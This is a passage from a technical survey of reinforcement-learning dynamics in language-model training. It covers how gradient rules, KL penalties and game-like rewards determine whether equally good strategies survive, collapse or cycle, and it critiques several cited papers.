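Under the replicator equation, A initially grows by 0.15 per unit of time and B by 0.10. Both rates are 50% of the strategy's current share, so the ratio of A to B stays at 1.5. Accuracy reaches 99% at t = 4.6, with A at 59.4% and B at 39.6%. Filtering and refitting led to the same result, and here too, nothing restores the 60/40 split if noise in the samples disturbs it.

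The two rules differ because the ordinary gradient includes the factor p_i. A strategy contributes to an update only when the policy samples it, so B's logit receives two pushes for every three that A's receives. The natural gradient compensates by allowing larger changes to the logit of a rare strategy, because changing that logit barely affects the output distribution.

### Why the leader takes everything, slowly

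Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, worked out what ordinary gradient ascent does to the shares. They tracked exp(−z) instead of z. With Z for the sum of the exp(z_k), the chain rule gives

d/dt exp(−z_i) = −exp(−z_i) × p_i (r_i − J) = −(r_i − J)/Z.

The right-hand side now depends on the strategy only through its reward. A and B have equal rewards, so exp(−z_A) and exp(−z_B) fall at the same rate and their difference stays constant.

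Set each logit to the logarithm of its starting probability. Then exp(−z_A) is 3.33 and exp(−z_B) is 5, and they stay 1.67 apart for the whole of training. The ratio of A to B is

p_A/p_B = exp(−z_B)/exp(−z_A) = 1 + 1.67/exp(−z_A).

As z_A rises, exp(−z_A) shrinks and the ratio grows. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that failures vanish and that any initial lead among the best strategies keeps increasing. They leave open whether the runner-up retains a fixed share in the limit.

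The paper's own equations imply that B's share goes to zero in the simple model. The rates of change of all the logits add up to zero, so their sum is constant. Since the logit for failure falls without limit, at least one of the others must rise without limit. A's and B's logits cannot both do so, because exp(−z_A) and exp(−z_B) would then both approach zero and could not stay 1.67 apart. A's logit therefore keeps rising while B's levels off. The same argument covers any number of equally good strategies, provided that one leads at the start.

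Solving the equations for the example shows how long this takes.

| Ratio of A to B | Success rate | Training time t |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 84% | 5.6 |
| 4.8 | 99% | 66 |
| 9 | 99.8% | 267 |
| 99 | 99.999% | about 35,000 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, the ratio reaches 9 after about 2,700 updates and 99 after about 350,000. Late in training it grows only with the square root of time, because the updates to both logits depend on the gap between a reward of 1 and the average reward. That gap equals the failure rate, which is approaching zero. A run that stops at 99% accuracy would show 83% of successes from A and 17% from B, which one could easily mistake for a stable mixture.

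With very large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the speed of training but not the path it follows, so the first two columns of the table stay the same. Late growth becomes roughly proportional to time instead of its square root. This holds only while most groups still contain a failure. After that, most groups contribute no gradient and the split between strategies nearly stops changing, whereas under rejection sampling it keeps drifting even when every output is correct.

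But ordinary gradient ascent doesn't always amplify a lead. Suppose the model first picks a method, A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. It then does the arithmetic, which takes the same skill with either method, and gets it right half the time. As before, 30% of attempts succeed with A, 20% succeed with B and 50% fail, but the expected reward now depends only on the arithmetic. The gradient on the choice of method is therefore zero, so the split stays at 60/40 while accuracy rises to 100%.

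If each method has its own arithmetic skill, A's improves faster because A gets more practice. A is then more reliable for a while, and the policy shifts toward it because it actually earns more reward. A language model probably has some skills common to both methods and others specific to one, so none of these equations can predict the methods' shares exactly.

### Does maximising expected reward cause collapse?

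Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, make a much stronger claim. They argue that collapse onto a few outcomes is inevitable under the usual objective, and that exploration, regularisation and the choice of algorithm make no difference to this. Their theorem, equation 2 of the paper, concerns a softmax policy that follows the ordinary gradient. For any two outcomes i and j,

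d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j,

where a_i = r_i − J is the advantage. The proof takes the gradient derived above and subtracts one logit's rate of change from the other's, and it is correct.

For A and B both advantages equal the failure rate p_F, so the theorem reduces to

d/dt log(p_A/p_B) = p_F (p_A − p_B),

which starts at 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The rate is positive, so the more common strategy does pull away. This is a real "rich get richer" effect between equally good outcomes, with no sampling noise involved.

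The advantage here is the failure rate, so it falls toward zero as A and B take over. At a ratio of 9 to 1, the log-ratio is growing at less than 0.002, against 0.05 at the start. Sinha and colleagues nevertheless infer that the log-ratio grows linearly and the ratio exponentially. That would follow if the right-hand side stayed constant or grew, and they argue that it grows because a larger p_A means a larger push even at a constant advantage, but the advantage cannot stay constant here. Exponential growth does occur under the natural gradient when rewards differ, since the log-ratio then changes at the constant rate r_i − r_j. The paper's abstract describes the log-ratio as changing linearly with the difference in reward. With equal rewards that difference is zero, so by that description there would be no collapse.

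The claim that the runner-up inevitably disappears is better supported. Under ordinary softmax gradient flow, it disappears in the limit if the policy starts with some failures and one strategy ahead. If the policy starts without failures, every split is stationary, so the runner-up keeps its share. The result also depends on the algorithm, since the natural gradient maximises the same expected reward but keeps the ratio of the two strategies at 1.5. The ratio also stays fixed in the shared-skill example, even with the ordinary gradient.

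So the objective alone is probably not the cause. d'Aliberti and colleagues, who extend the winner-takes-all analysis to the modes in their benchmark, attribute concentration to the training dynamics and state that binary rewards alone do not favour it. As a rare mode's chance of appearing in a batch approaches zero, so does its expected contribution to the gradient, which makes recovery slow. Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui (2026), in *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL*, draw a similar distinction for diffusion language models, which write by removing noise from a whole passage over several steps. Many sequences of steps can lead to the same text. They prove that shifting probability among these sequences leaves the expected reward unchanged, and argue that updates from samples can make such a flat objective unstable.

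Sinha and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles the running example. On a small grid, an agent could reach either of two endpoints with equal rewards, by 35 paths to one and 7 paths to the other. GRPO with an entropy bonus, a reward for spreading probability out, found both endpoints early in training. It nevertheless ended with nearly all its samples at the endpoint with more paths. A policy that chose evenly among all 42 paths would end there only 83% of the time, so the result goes beyond the head start. (Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the outcome's frequency, kept both endpoints in use.)

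The experiment shows that an entropy bonus can be too weak to preserve the second endpoint. The paper makes the broader claim that equation 2 holds regardless of entropy bonuses or KL penalties, "as long as the objective remains expected return". This condition greatly weakens the claim, because adding either term changes the objective.

### What a KL penalty preserves

With a KL penalty, training maximises

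Σ p_i r_i − β Σ p_i log(p_i/q_i),

where q is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, with the probabilities constrained to add up to 1, the derivative with respect to each p_i must be the same number:

r_i − β log(p_i/q_i) − β = constant.

Solving for p_i gives

p_i = q_i exp(r_i/β) / C,

where C makes the total equal to 1. The optimal policy is the reference policy with each output reweighted by an exponential of its reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* derives the same formula and notes that the objective is strictly concave in the probabilities, so there is exactly one optimum. (That depends on fixed rewards. Rewards that change with the policy can remove the guarantee.)

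If the reference is the starting policy, A and B get the same multiplier because they have the same reward, so their ratio stays at 1.5. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and failures drop to about 0.005% of outputs. The optimum is therefore almost perfectly accurate and still has a 60/40 split between A and B.

The claim of independence from regularisation fails at this point. With the penalty included, once the failures have gone, ordinary gradient flow obeys

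d/dt log(p_A/p_B) = −2β p_A p_B log[(p_A/p_B)/1.5].

If A's share exceeds 60%, the right-hand side is negative and the ratio falls back. Elsewhere in the paper, Sinha and colleagues make the more defensible claim that a KL penalty opposes the pressure toward collapse and needs careful tuning. The pull toward 60/40 can indeed be very weak. Near the optimum, a deviation shrinks at a rate of about 0.48β, so removing most of it takes a training time of about 200 when β = 0.01. Early training can push the policy toward A much faster than that, and a run may end before the penalty has restored the balance.

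Unequal rewards are a more serious problem. In general the ratio at the optimum is

1.5 × exp((r_A − r_B)/β).

Suppose A earns 0.05 more than B on average, perhaps because B's longer calculations contain more errors or because the reward includes a small penalty for length. The ratio of A to B is then about 2.5 to 1 at β = 0.1 and about 220 to 1 at β = 0.01. If B earns the extra 0.05 instead, B ends up about 99 times as common as A at β = 0.01, even though A started out more common. At β = 0, a persistent gap of any size eventually eliminates the worse strategy.

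*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because no behaviour disappears completely at the optimum. But at a ratio of 220 to 1, B makes up only 0.45% of outputs, and a group of eight samples contains it less than 4% of the time. For all practical purposes, reaching the optimum has caused the policy to lose B.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) take the opposite position in the title of their paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, which is the source of Sinha and colleagues' term "outcome-level mode collapse". The formula is compatible with both positions. Strictly, the optimum always includes every mode, but a small β nearly excludes modes whose reward is only slightly lower. Equal rewards do not prevent collapse either if the reference is already lopsided. If the reference uses A for 999 out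 of 1,000 successes, so does the target. In both cases the objective specifies the collapsed policy, so better optimisation would only reach it sooner. Ahmadi and colleagues train their diffusion models toward a target of this exponential kind because it preserves the reference proportions among equally rewarded outputs, which helps only to the extent that those proportions are worth preserving.

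The formula is also an idealisation of what GRPO does. Nobody can compute the KL divergence over all possible outputs, so GRPO estimates it from samples. The estimator it uses has the right average value for the reverse KL, but Zhang and Ba list its gradient as that of the forward KL. In the three-way example, a forward-KL penalty puts the optimum at

p_i = β q_i/(λ − r_i),

where λ makes the total equal to 1. Equal rewards still give 1.5 to 1. A gap of 0.05 gives about 3.3 to 1 at β = 0.1 and about 25 to 1 at β = 0.01, where the exponential formula had 220. The policy also fails more often, in nearly 5% of outputs at β = 0.1. So the choice of estimator, which looks like an implementation detail, can decide whether B keeps about 3.8% of outputs or about 0.45%.

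Zhang and Ba replace the fixed reference with a moving average of the policy's recent parameters. This should weaken the protection for B, because a reference that follows the policy to 80/20 will hold it there. They also derive the condition under which the gap between policy and reference oscillates or grows. It depends on the learning rate, β, the speed of the moving average and the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix. The number of successful strategies does not enter this condition separately, so a run can become unstable in this way even with only one strategy.

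### Strategies that the samples miss

A KL penalty preserves the ratio of A to B only if the rewards used in training count both as successes. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when some correct outputs are not rewarded. In the paper's model, a checker grades a set of outputs from the original policy, and every output outside that set, even a correct one, has an estimated reward of 0. Training then finds the policy that is optimal for these estimated rewards under the KL penalty.

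They prove that the more probable a correct output is at the start, the more likely it is to gain probability, and call this *selection bias*. With five samples from the example policy, there is a 30% chance of seeing A but not B and a 14% chance of seeing B but not A. If only A turns up, B counts as a failure, and at β = 0.1 its share at the optimum falls from 20% to about 0.003%. Drift would take many rounds to cause a loss this large, but here one unlucky batch followed by full optimisation is enough. In practice each update is much smaller and the next batch offers another chance to find B, so the calculation exaggerates the danger of a single batch.

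The second result in the paper, *reinforcement bias*, assumes that every correct output receives its reward of 1. Each correct output then gains probability in proportion to its original probability. In the example, A gains 30 percentage points and B gains 20, so the more common output gains more in absolute terms, but the split stays at 60/40. Gai and colleagues present this as a further cause of diversity collapse because they consider the boosts to common outputs disproportionately large, but the boosts are exactly proportionate. Their own measure of diversity, a normalised variance over the correct outputs, equals minus PCMD and is −0.48 both before and after training. Of the two biases, only selection bias removes variety among correct outputs.

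### Choosing among strategies in real language models

Barzdukas and colleagues tested their account of competing strategies on real language models. They first fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a 1-billion-parameter model, on a mixture of answers to multiple-choice questions from two invented characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answered correctly when the prompt carried the label "Distribution: A" and refused when it carried "Distribution: B". Bob did the reverse. Each answer began with the character's name, which showed which strategy the model was using. After this stage, the model chose each name about half the time.

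They then trained the model with GRPO on questions with label A only. The reward depended on the answer, not the name. The probability of Alice rose to nearly 1. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on label A but fell from 40% to zero on label B, although the underlying questions were identical. The same happened in a 27-billion-parameter model, where accuracy rose from 46% to 92% on label A and again fell to zero on label B. With twenty characters who each answered three of six labels, training on three labels selected the one character who answered all three.

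In another version, the strategies had no names. The model reasoned in either English or Chinese, and the language determined which label it would answer. Training only on prompts with the label that went with Chinese, with a KL penalty of 0.04, raised the share of Chinese reasoning on those prompts from 42% to 97%. On prompts with the other label, which never appeared in this stage of training, the share rose from 40% to 95% and accuracy fell from 55% to 11%. Training that favours a strategy on one kind of prompt can evidently displace a different strategy on another kind.

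These experiments agree with the mathematics for unequal rewards. One strategy answered the training prompts and the other refused them, so every update rule in this section predicts that the refusing strategy will decline. With one partial exception, the experiments provide little evidence about equally good strategies.

That exception used three characters with different cutoff years. Cutoff-2024 answered questions labelled 2024 and refused later ones, Cutoff-2025 answered questions up to 2025, and Cutoff-2026 answered questions up to 2026. They made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the fine-tuning data. GRPO then trained the model on questions labelled 2025. Cutoff-2025 and Cutoff-2026 both answer these, so their rewards were about equal, but Cutoff-2025 started with three times as much fine-tuning data as Cutoff-2026.

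A rule that preserves ratios would let Cutoff-2025 reach at most 75%, but it reached 81%. Cutoff-2026 therefore had at most 19%, so Cutoff-2025's lead had grown to at least about 4.3 to one. Softmax gradient flow predicts a change in this direction, but the evidence is weak because the fine-tuned model may not have started at exactly three to one. The paper's appendix also describes counting names in answers that the model produced by always taking its most probable token, which exaggerates any lead.

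Training then continued for 500 steps on questions labelled 2026, which only Cutoff-2026 answers, and Cutoff-2026's share rose to 96%. This minority strategy had remained common enough after the earlier stage to recover once the reward favoured it.

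## Mathematical analysis and small games: when training cycles instead of settling

Cutoff-2026 recovered because the researchers changed the training questions, which changed the reward for each strategy. If they had kept alternating between the two sets of questions, each strategy's share would probably have alternated too. Training can produce such a cycle by itself only if a strategy's reward depends on how often the policy, or a rival learner, uses it.

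### Why fixed rewards do not produce cycles

When each strategy has a fixed reward, the average reward J can only rise. Under the replicator equation from the previous section,

dJ/dt = Σ p_i (r_i − J)²,

which is the variance of the reward. It is zero only if every strategy still in use earns the same amount, and in that case the shares don't change either. To complete a cycle, the policy would have to come back to shares that it had left, but those shares have a lower J than it has since reached. Ordinary gradient ascent has the same property. So does training with a KL penalty toward a fixed reference, if J includes the penalty.

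The argument assumes small steps along the exact gradient. Even with fixed rewards, sampling noise makes the shares drift randomly, and too large a learning rate makes them overshoot. Zhang and Ba's moving reference policy is another exception because it changes the objective during training.

Rewards that depend on the shares remove the guarantee, but they need not cause cycling. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), the outcome depends on whether the game has a *potential*, a single quantity that rises whenever any learner improves its own reward. If it has one, the learners' updates increase it together, much as a single policy's updates increase J. Without one, their updates can move them around an equilibrium instead of toward it.

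A and B alone cannot cycle in the simple model, even if their rewards depend on their shares. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, derive the average policy-gradient update for a softmax policy with two actions. With x for the share of A, α for the learning rate and ΔG for the amount by which A out-earns B, it is

dx/dt = 2α x² (1 − x)² ΔG.

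If ΔG depends only on x, the share of A, then x always moves in the same direction from any given value, so it can't rise past 60% and later fall back past it. A cycle needs a third strategy, a second learner or some memory of earlier policies, such as momentum in the optimiser. A large network can still swing between two methods because many other quantities change along with the share of A, but something besides the two shares must drive the swings.

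Russell and colleagues also give an example in which rewards change but learning still settles. Their agents choose whether to cooperate with a partner or exploit it, and under one rule a pair stays together only if both cooperated. Cooperation is then advantageous only if the agents differ enough from one another, so the incentive changes as the population learns. If cooperation is advantageous at the start, the average dynamics converge to a population that cooperates more often than it did initially, but not always.

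### Rock-paper-scissors among three correct methods

Suppose that the digit-7 question has a third correct method, C, which writes out every number. A judge model compares pairs of outputs and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Each output earns +1 for beating another output from the same policy, −1 for losing and 0 against its own method. The expected reward of A is then p_B − p_C, because A gains when B is common and loses when C is. The replicator equation becomes

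dp_A/dt = p_A (p_B − p_C),

dp_B/dt = p_B (p_C − p_A),

dp_C/dt = p_C (p_A − p_B).

The average reward has dropped out because it is always zero, every win being another output's loss.

If A starts at 50%, B at 30% and C at 20%, A and C grow at first while B shrinks. As B becomes rare, A wins less often and C loses less often, so C overtakes A. B then recovers by beating C, and the cycle repeats.

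Dividing each equation by its own share gives the growth rate of that share's logarithm. The three rates are p_B − p_C, p_C − p_A and p_A − p_B, which add up to zero, so the product p_A p_B p_C never changes. Here it stays at 0.03. The product would be 1/27, or about 0.037, at an even split and zero if a method were lost, so the policy can neither reach an even split nor lose a method. It moves around a closed loop on which each share swings between about 18% and 52%. One trip around a small loop near the even split takes a training time of 2π√3, or about 10.9, which is about 109 updates at a learning rate of 0.1.

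The *time average* of the shares does converge. Over one complete loop, log p_A returns to its starting value, so p_B − p_C must average zero, which means B and C have the same average share. By the same argument, the second equation shows that C and A have the same average share, so each method averages one third.

Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, prove the general result for games in which one strategy's gain is another's loss. If some equilibrium uses every strategy, training from almost every starting policy returns arbitrarily close to that policy infinitely often. If no equilibrium uses every strategy, the strategies that appear in no equilibrium die out. So even with rewards of this kind, training can permanently lose a strategy instead of cycling.

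*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) proves recurrence for a broad family of learning rules, not just the replicator equation, in two-player zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every strategy. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) studies rock-paper-scissors when the payoffs change as well as the strategies. Play still never settles, but its time average converges to the equilibrium.

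### The current policy and the average policy

During training on this game, the *current policy* (the latest checkpoint) never stops changing, but the *average policy* converges to one third each. The average policy is what a user would get by picking a past checkpoint at random for each question.

Play can average out close to an equilibrium even when the policy at each step is far from it. Matching pennies is a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) uses it as the standard example of replicator play that cycles around an equilibrium while its time average converges there. Garrido-Merchán applies a cruder rule to the same game, in which each player always plays the best reply to the opponent's past moves. After 20,000 steps, each player has shown heads 50.25% of the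 time, close to the equilibrium of 50%. But at any given step each player's policy is to show one side with certainty, so an opponent who knew the policy would win every time.

Obtaining the average policy takes extra work with a neural network, because averaging the parameters of several checkpoints does not in general give a model that mixes their outputs. One has to either keep the checkpoints or train another network to imitate past play. Neural fictitious self-play, which Garrido-Merchán describes, does the latter.

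Real training also takes steps of finite size, which turn the closed loop into an outward spiral. In a common rule, *multiplicative weights*, each update multiplies every share by exp(η × reward), where η is the learning rate, and then divides the results by their total, Z, so that the shares add up to 1. The three rewards add up to zero, so the exponentials multiply to 1 and each update only divides the product of the shares by Z³. Because the exponential curves upward and the average reward is zero, Z is slightly above 1 whenever the rewards differ. The product therefore falls at every step, by about 0.06% at the start of the example with η = 0.1.

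This adds up over a long run. Garrido-Merchán has two players play rock-paper-scissors with η = 0.1, both starting near an even split. The sum of their KL divergences from the even split grows from 0.036 to 1.202 in 2,000 steps. Near the edge, where one method has almost no probability, a finite batch of samples may miss that method completely. If A disappears, B beats C every time, so a cycle can end in mode collapse. Nobody could then tell from the finished model alone that training had cycled.

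An entropy bonus makes the spiral turn inward. Garrido-Merchán gives a version of the replicator equation with an entropy term that pushes every policy toward uniform. In the three-method example, a bonus of weight τ adds −τ log p_i to the reward of method i, which favours rare methods. The product p_A p_B p_C now rises until the three methods are equally likely. Near this even split, the distance from it shrinks as exp(−τt), so with τ = 0.05 each loop is about 42% smaller than the last. With discrete steps, the bonus also has to outweigh the outward drift, so τ must exceed roughly η/6, or about 0.017 at η = 0.1.

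The equilibrium of this game is already an even split. If the stakes were unequal, so that the equilibrium had A at 50%, the bonus would still make training settle, but at shares somewhat closer to even than that equilibrium.

### Two players who must match, or must differ

Two learners who want the same thing behave quite differently from the three competing methods. Suppose one model writes the first step of a solution and another, which cannot see that step, writes the second. They earn 1 if both use A or both use B, and 0 if they mix. If the first uses A with probability x and the second with probability y, they succeed with probability

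xy + (1 − x)(1 − y).

When both choose between A and B with a fair coin, they earn 0.5. Neither can gain by changing, because A and B each succeed half the time against such a partner. But this balance is unstable. If both drift to choosing A 51% of the time, A earns 0.51 and B only 0.49, so A's share grows, and its advantage grows too. Under the replicator equation, both choose A 99% of the time after a training time of about 11. If they had drifted to 49% instead, both would have settled on B.

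This reward depends on a partner's choices and changes throughout training, but training doesn't cycle. The players share a single reward, which serves as the game's potential function, so their updates increase it until only one method is left, with perfect accuracy but a loss of variety.

Reversing the rule so that the players must choose different methods gives the game that Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call the XOR game. With separate policies it is the matching game with one player's labels swapped, and Fu and colleagues prove that policy gradient can learn an optimal solution. But researchers often give all players a copy of one policy to save parameters. If that policy chooses A with probability α, the players differ with probability

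2α(1 − α),

which is at most 0.5.

Training reaches this maximum and stays there. If α is above one half, B is the rarer choice and succeeds more often, so the policy moves back toward 50/50. Mixing is now stable, and half of the attempts fail however long training continues. In the digit-7 question, this corresponds to a policy that converges but keeps producing hybrids.

Fu and colleagues also examine *value decomposition*, which learns a separate score for each player's actions and picks the highest-scoring action for each player. They say that these methods fundamentally fail to converge on the game. They prove that no such set of scores can represent the game's payoffs, and in their experiment the fitting error never reaches zero. But training can still settle on a wrong answer, and the scores' inability to represent the payoffs is enough to explain the error.

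Either a fixed order of play or a random number can remove the 0.5 limit. Fu and colleagues let the second player see the first player's action, much as a language model conditions on its own earlier steps, so a single policy can represent every successful combination. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026), the players move simultaneously and share one policy, but each draws a random number and announces it. The policy can then learn that the player with the higher number takes one action and the other player takes the other. This solved the game every time, with two players and two actions and with three players and three actions. Baselines with a deterministic shared policy stayed near 0.5 in the two-player game. The rule learned with two players did not transfer to three.

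### A generator that chases a ring

The best-known example of a model moving between targets comes from generative adversarial networks. A *generator* produces samples, a *discriminator* learns to distinguish them from real data, and the generator is rewarded for fooling the discriminator. In 2016, Metz and colleagues trained one of these networks on points from several Gaussian clusters arranged in a ring. The generator put nearly all its samples on one cluster, the discriminator learned to reject samples there, and the generator moved to another cluster. It kept moving round the ring without ever covering it. This is non-convergence in the strict sense, with mode collapse throughout.

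Garrido-Merchán later found the rotation in a much smaller problem, which he calls the bilinear core of the adversarial objective. One player picks a number x to maximise xy, and the other picks y to minimise it. The only equilibrium is at x = y = 0. If both players follow their own gradients with step size η, each update multiplies their distance from that point by √(1 + η²). This is above 1 for every η, so smaller steps slow the divergence but don't stop it. At η = 0.1, players who start at (1, 1) go from 1.41 away from the equilibrium to 3.83 away after 200 steps.

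This problem has only one target, so adversarial training can't rotate because of multiple modes. When there are several clusters, the generator can move between them, but it leaves each one because of the discriminator's response. The remedies fit this explanation. When Metz and colleagues included the discriminator's next several updates in the generator's training, the generator's output spread over the ring. In the bilinear game, the *extragradient* method takes a trial step, computes the gradients there and applies them from the original position. Each update then shrinks the distance to the equilibrium, which falls to 0.52 after 200 steps.

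*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* sets up a similar contest between language models. A generator inserts errors into correct reasoning steps, and a reward model learns to catch them. The paper identifies cycling as a risk and adds KL penalties, entropy bonuses and an update that uses the previous gradient to counter rotation. Half of the reward model's training data are errors from current and past versions of the generator, so that the reward model does not forget how to catch earlier kinds of error.

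The paper also claims to prove convergence to a unique equilibrium, but one step does not hold in general. The penalties make each player's objective concave in its own policy, and the paper infers from this that the joint dynamics contract. That inference fails if each player's gradient responds to the other player more strongly than the penalty can offset, which can happen because the game is not zero-sum. A large enough penalty would make the inference valid. Solvers supervised by the resulting reward model scored on average 3.4 percentage points higher than those supervised by the strongest baseline. This supports the design as a whole but does not show that training would have cycled without it.

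### Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

A language model can also be trained without a checker. In *test-time reinforcement learning*, it answers each problem many times and earns a reward for answers that match the majority. The reward therefore depends on how often the model gives each answer, as in rock-paper-scissors, so cycling is conceivable.

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, model the simplest version, a matching game that the policy plays against itself, in which the reward for answer i is its own probability, p_i. Under this reward, the chance that two samples agree, Σp_i², can only rise, so it is a potential function and the probabilities cannot cycle. The policy converges to the answer that was most common at the start, even if that answer is wrong.

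They then add an exploration term of strength c that pulls the policy toward giving all n answers equally often. This system also has a potential, and they prove that every solution converges to a single equilibrium, whose type depends on c. When c is below 1/n, only policies with one dominant answer are stable. When c is above n/(4(n − 1)), only the even spread is stable. Between these values, the outcome depends on the starting policy.

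With ten possible answers, the boundaries are 0.1 and about 0.28. At c = 0.2, a policy that starts with 20% on its leading answer and the rest split equally among the other nine returns to 10% on each answer. If the leading answer starts at 25% instead, its probability rises to about 76% and stays there. Two runs with identical settings can therefore both converge, but to very different policies.

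The boundaries depend considerably on details of the reward. With 16 samples per problem, they are 0.0875 and 0.2431 for the agreement reward but 0.363 and 0.766 for the majority reward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also shifts them. If GRPO divides the agreement reward but not the exploration term, undoing a collapse requires a coefficient about 6.5 times as large.

The theorem describes one problem at a time under exact gradients, so it does not rule out cycling in a full language model. Hwang and Hwang's experiments did agree with its prediction. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a bonus for rare answers prevented a 1.5-billion-parameter model from collapsing and raised pass@32, but lowered pass@1. An exploration term that treats all answers alike preserves the order of the answers, so it cannot correct a wrong majority and can only keep the right answer among the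 samples.

These experiments show collapse, but it differs from the loss of method B. Most of the competing answers in the experiments are wrong, whereas methods A and B both reach the answer 19 and earn the same agreement reward. On a graph-colouring problem with six valid solutions, however, an agreement reward would discourage five of them.

*Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) followed rewards of this kind over longer runs. One reward measures agreement among final answers. The other, *self-certainty*, measures how far the model's next-token predictions are from uniform. The "multi-reward" in the paper's full title refers to the combination of these two scores, not to several ways of succeeding. The table gives results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

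| Reward in training | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Agreement only | 75.0% at step 60, 71.8% at step 120, 0.0% at step 140 |
| Self-certainty only | 22.4% at step 160, 0.0% at step 340 |
| Both | 65–73% up to step 200, 56.6% at step 240, 1.1% at step 260 |
| Both, with a penalty on selected tokens | 68.3% at step 160, 88.9% of its peak at step 340 |
| Correctness, from known answers | 74.9% at step 160, 97.7% of its peak at step 340 |

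Rewarding self-certainty alone drove token entropy from 2.4 to 0.08 by step 60 and shortened outputs from about 990 tokens to about 100, mostly fixed templates. When agreement was the only reward, entropy and length rose after the collapse, while the extracted answers converged on one dominant value. Monitoring token entropy would therefore have caught the first failure but not the second.

All three unpenalised runs with self-generated rewards collapsed, and the reported scores show no recovery that would suggest a cycle. Joarder and colleagues measured accuracy every 20 steps, so they could have missed a faster swing. They also ran each condition only once, so the exact steps at which accuracy fell may mean little. The comparison with the correctness reward is more informative. That run used the same base model and kept almost all of its accuracy, which suggests that the self-generated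 reward caused these collapses, at least over 340 steps.

### Self-play fine-tuning

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) sounds like the adversarial game above, but its opponent is the model's own previous version. In each iteration, the previous model answers a set of prompts, and training teaches the new model to prefer human-written answers to those. The loss depends on

λ log [π(y)/π_old(y)] − λ log [π(y′)/π_old(y′)],

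where y is the human answer, y′ the model's answer and λ a constant.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, argue that this objective becomes unstable as the model improves. If y′ is identical to y, the two terms cancel whatever the new policy is. The loss is then constant, so every policy is equally good and nothing keeps the model from drifting.

That is correct for identical texts, but it matters less when a prompt has several good answers. Suppose the model gives A and B exactly as often as the human writers do. Some pairs will still compare an A with a B, and the two orders will be equally common. Because the loss function is convex, any change to the ratio of A to B raises the loss on one kind of pair more than it lowers it on the other. Keeping the current policy therefore minimises the loss, so the variety in the answers provides the restoring force that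 Wang and colleagues find missing.

Their measurements show only mild fluctuation. Over five iterations, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with SPIN averaged 40.07, 39.84, 41.14, 40.92 and 40.62 points on ten benchmarks. It had scored 38.56 before training, so it never fell back to its starting level. Five values within 1.3 points of each other are too few to establish a cycle.

Their own method improved at every iteration and reached 43.47 points. It adds a comparison with the original model's answers, which stay different from the human ones, and it drops the previous model from the reward formula. Because the method makes both changes at once, the improvement does not show that a flat objective was limiting SPIN.

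## Experiments with repeated fine-tuning on a model's own successes

Unlike self-play fine-tuning, rejection-sampling fine-tuning needs no human-written answers. In the idealised version, only random drift changes the shares of two equally reliable methods. Real fine-tuning does not fit its samples exactly, so researchers need experiments to measure how it affects variety.

Several papers have tested versions of this loop. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared expert iteration with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. PPO estimates the expected reward with a second network, while GRPO uses a group of samples. *Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2025) tracked variety as well as accuracy. *RLoop* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) included reinforcement learning in each round, and *What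 pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) compared rejection sampling with GRPO.

| Study | Model and task | Rounds | Outputs kept for fine-tuning | Fine-tuning starts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Havrilla and colleagues | Llama-2, 7B and 13B; school-level word problems | 2 after training on human-written solutions, about 5 without | Correct ones, without duplicates, added to those of earlier rounds | The pretrained model |
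| Wu and colleagues | Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama-3 8B; common-sense questions, maths, programming | 5, the first on reference answers | Correct ones among 50 samples per problem | The previous round's model |
| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math 7B; competition maths | 3, each with 200 reinforcement-learning steps | Correct ones, only for problems solved less than 10% of the time | The model that began the round |
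| Rath and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B; school-level word problems | One continuous run of 187 updates | The shortest correct one of 8 | The current model |

### Accuracy rises, then levels off

Havrilla and colleagues first trained their models on human-written solutions to GSM8K. Two rounds of expert iteration then raised accuracy from 41% to 48% for the smaller model and from 48% to 53% for the larger one, and further rounds brought no improvement. PPO reached 44% and 51%. Without the initial training on human-written solutions, PPO was one point ahead on GSM8K, but expert iteration did much better on another set of word problems, scoring 58% to PPO's 44% with the smaller model.

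PPO also needed a KL penalty to avoid collapsing after more than a hundred updates. Expert iteration had no such penalty, but each round restarted from the pretrained model, which Havrilla and colleagues found crucial for the best results.

Policy gradients did better in later comparisons. GRPO beat rejection sampling in Chaudhry's experiment. Rath and colleagues measured 63.4% on GSM8K for GRPO and 57.1% for rejection sampling, which ended slightly below the starting model. Keeping only the shortest correct output may have lowered the rejection-sampling score.

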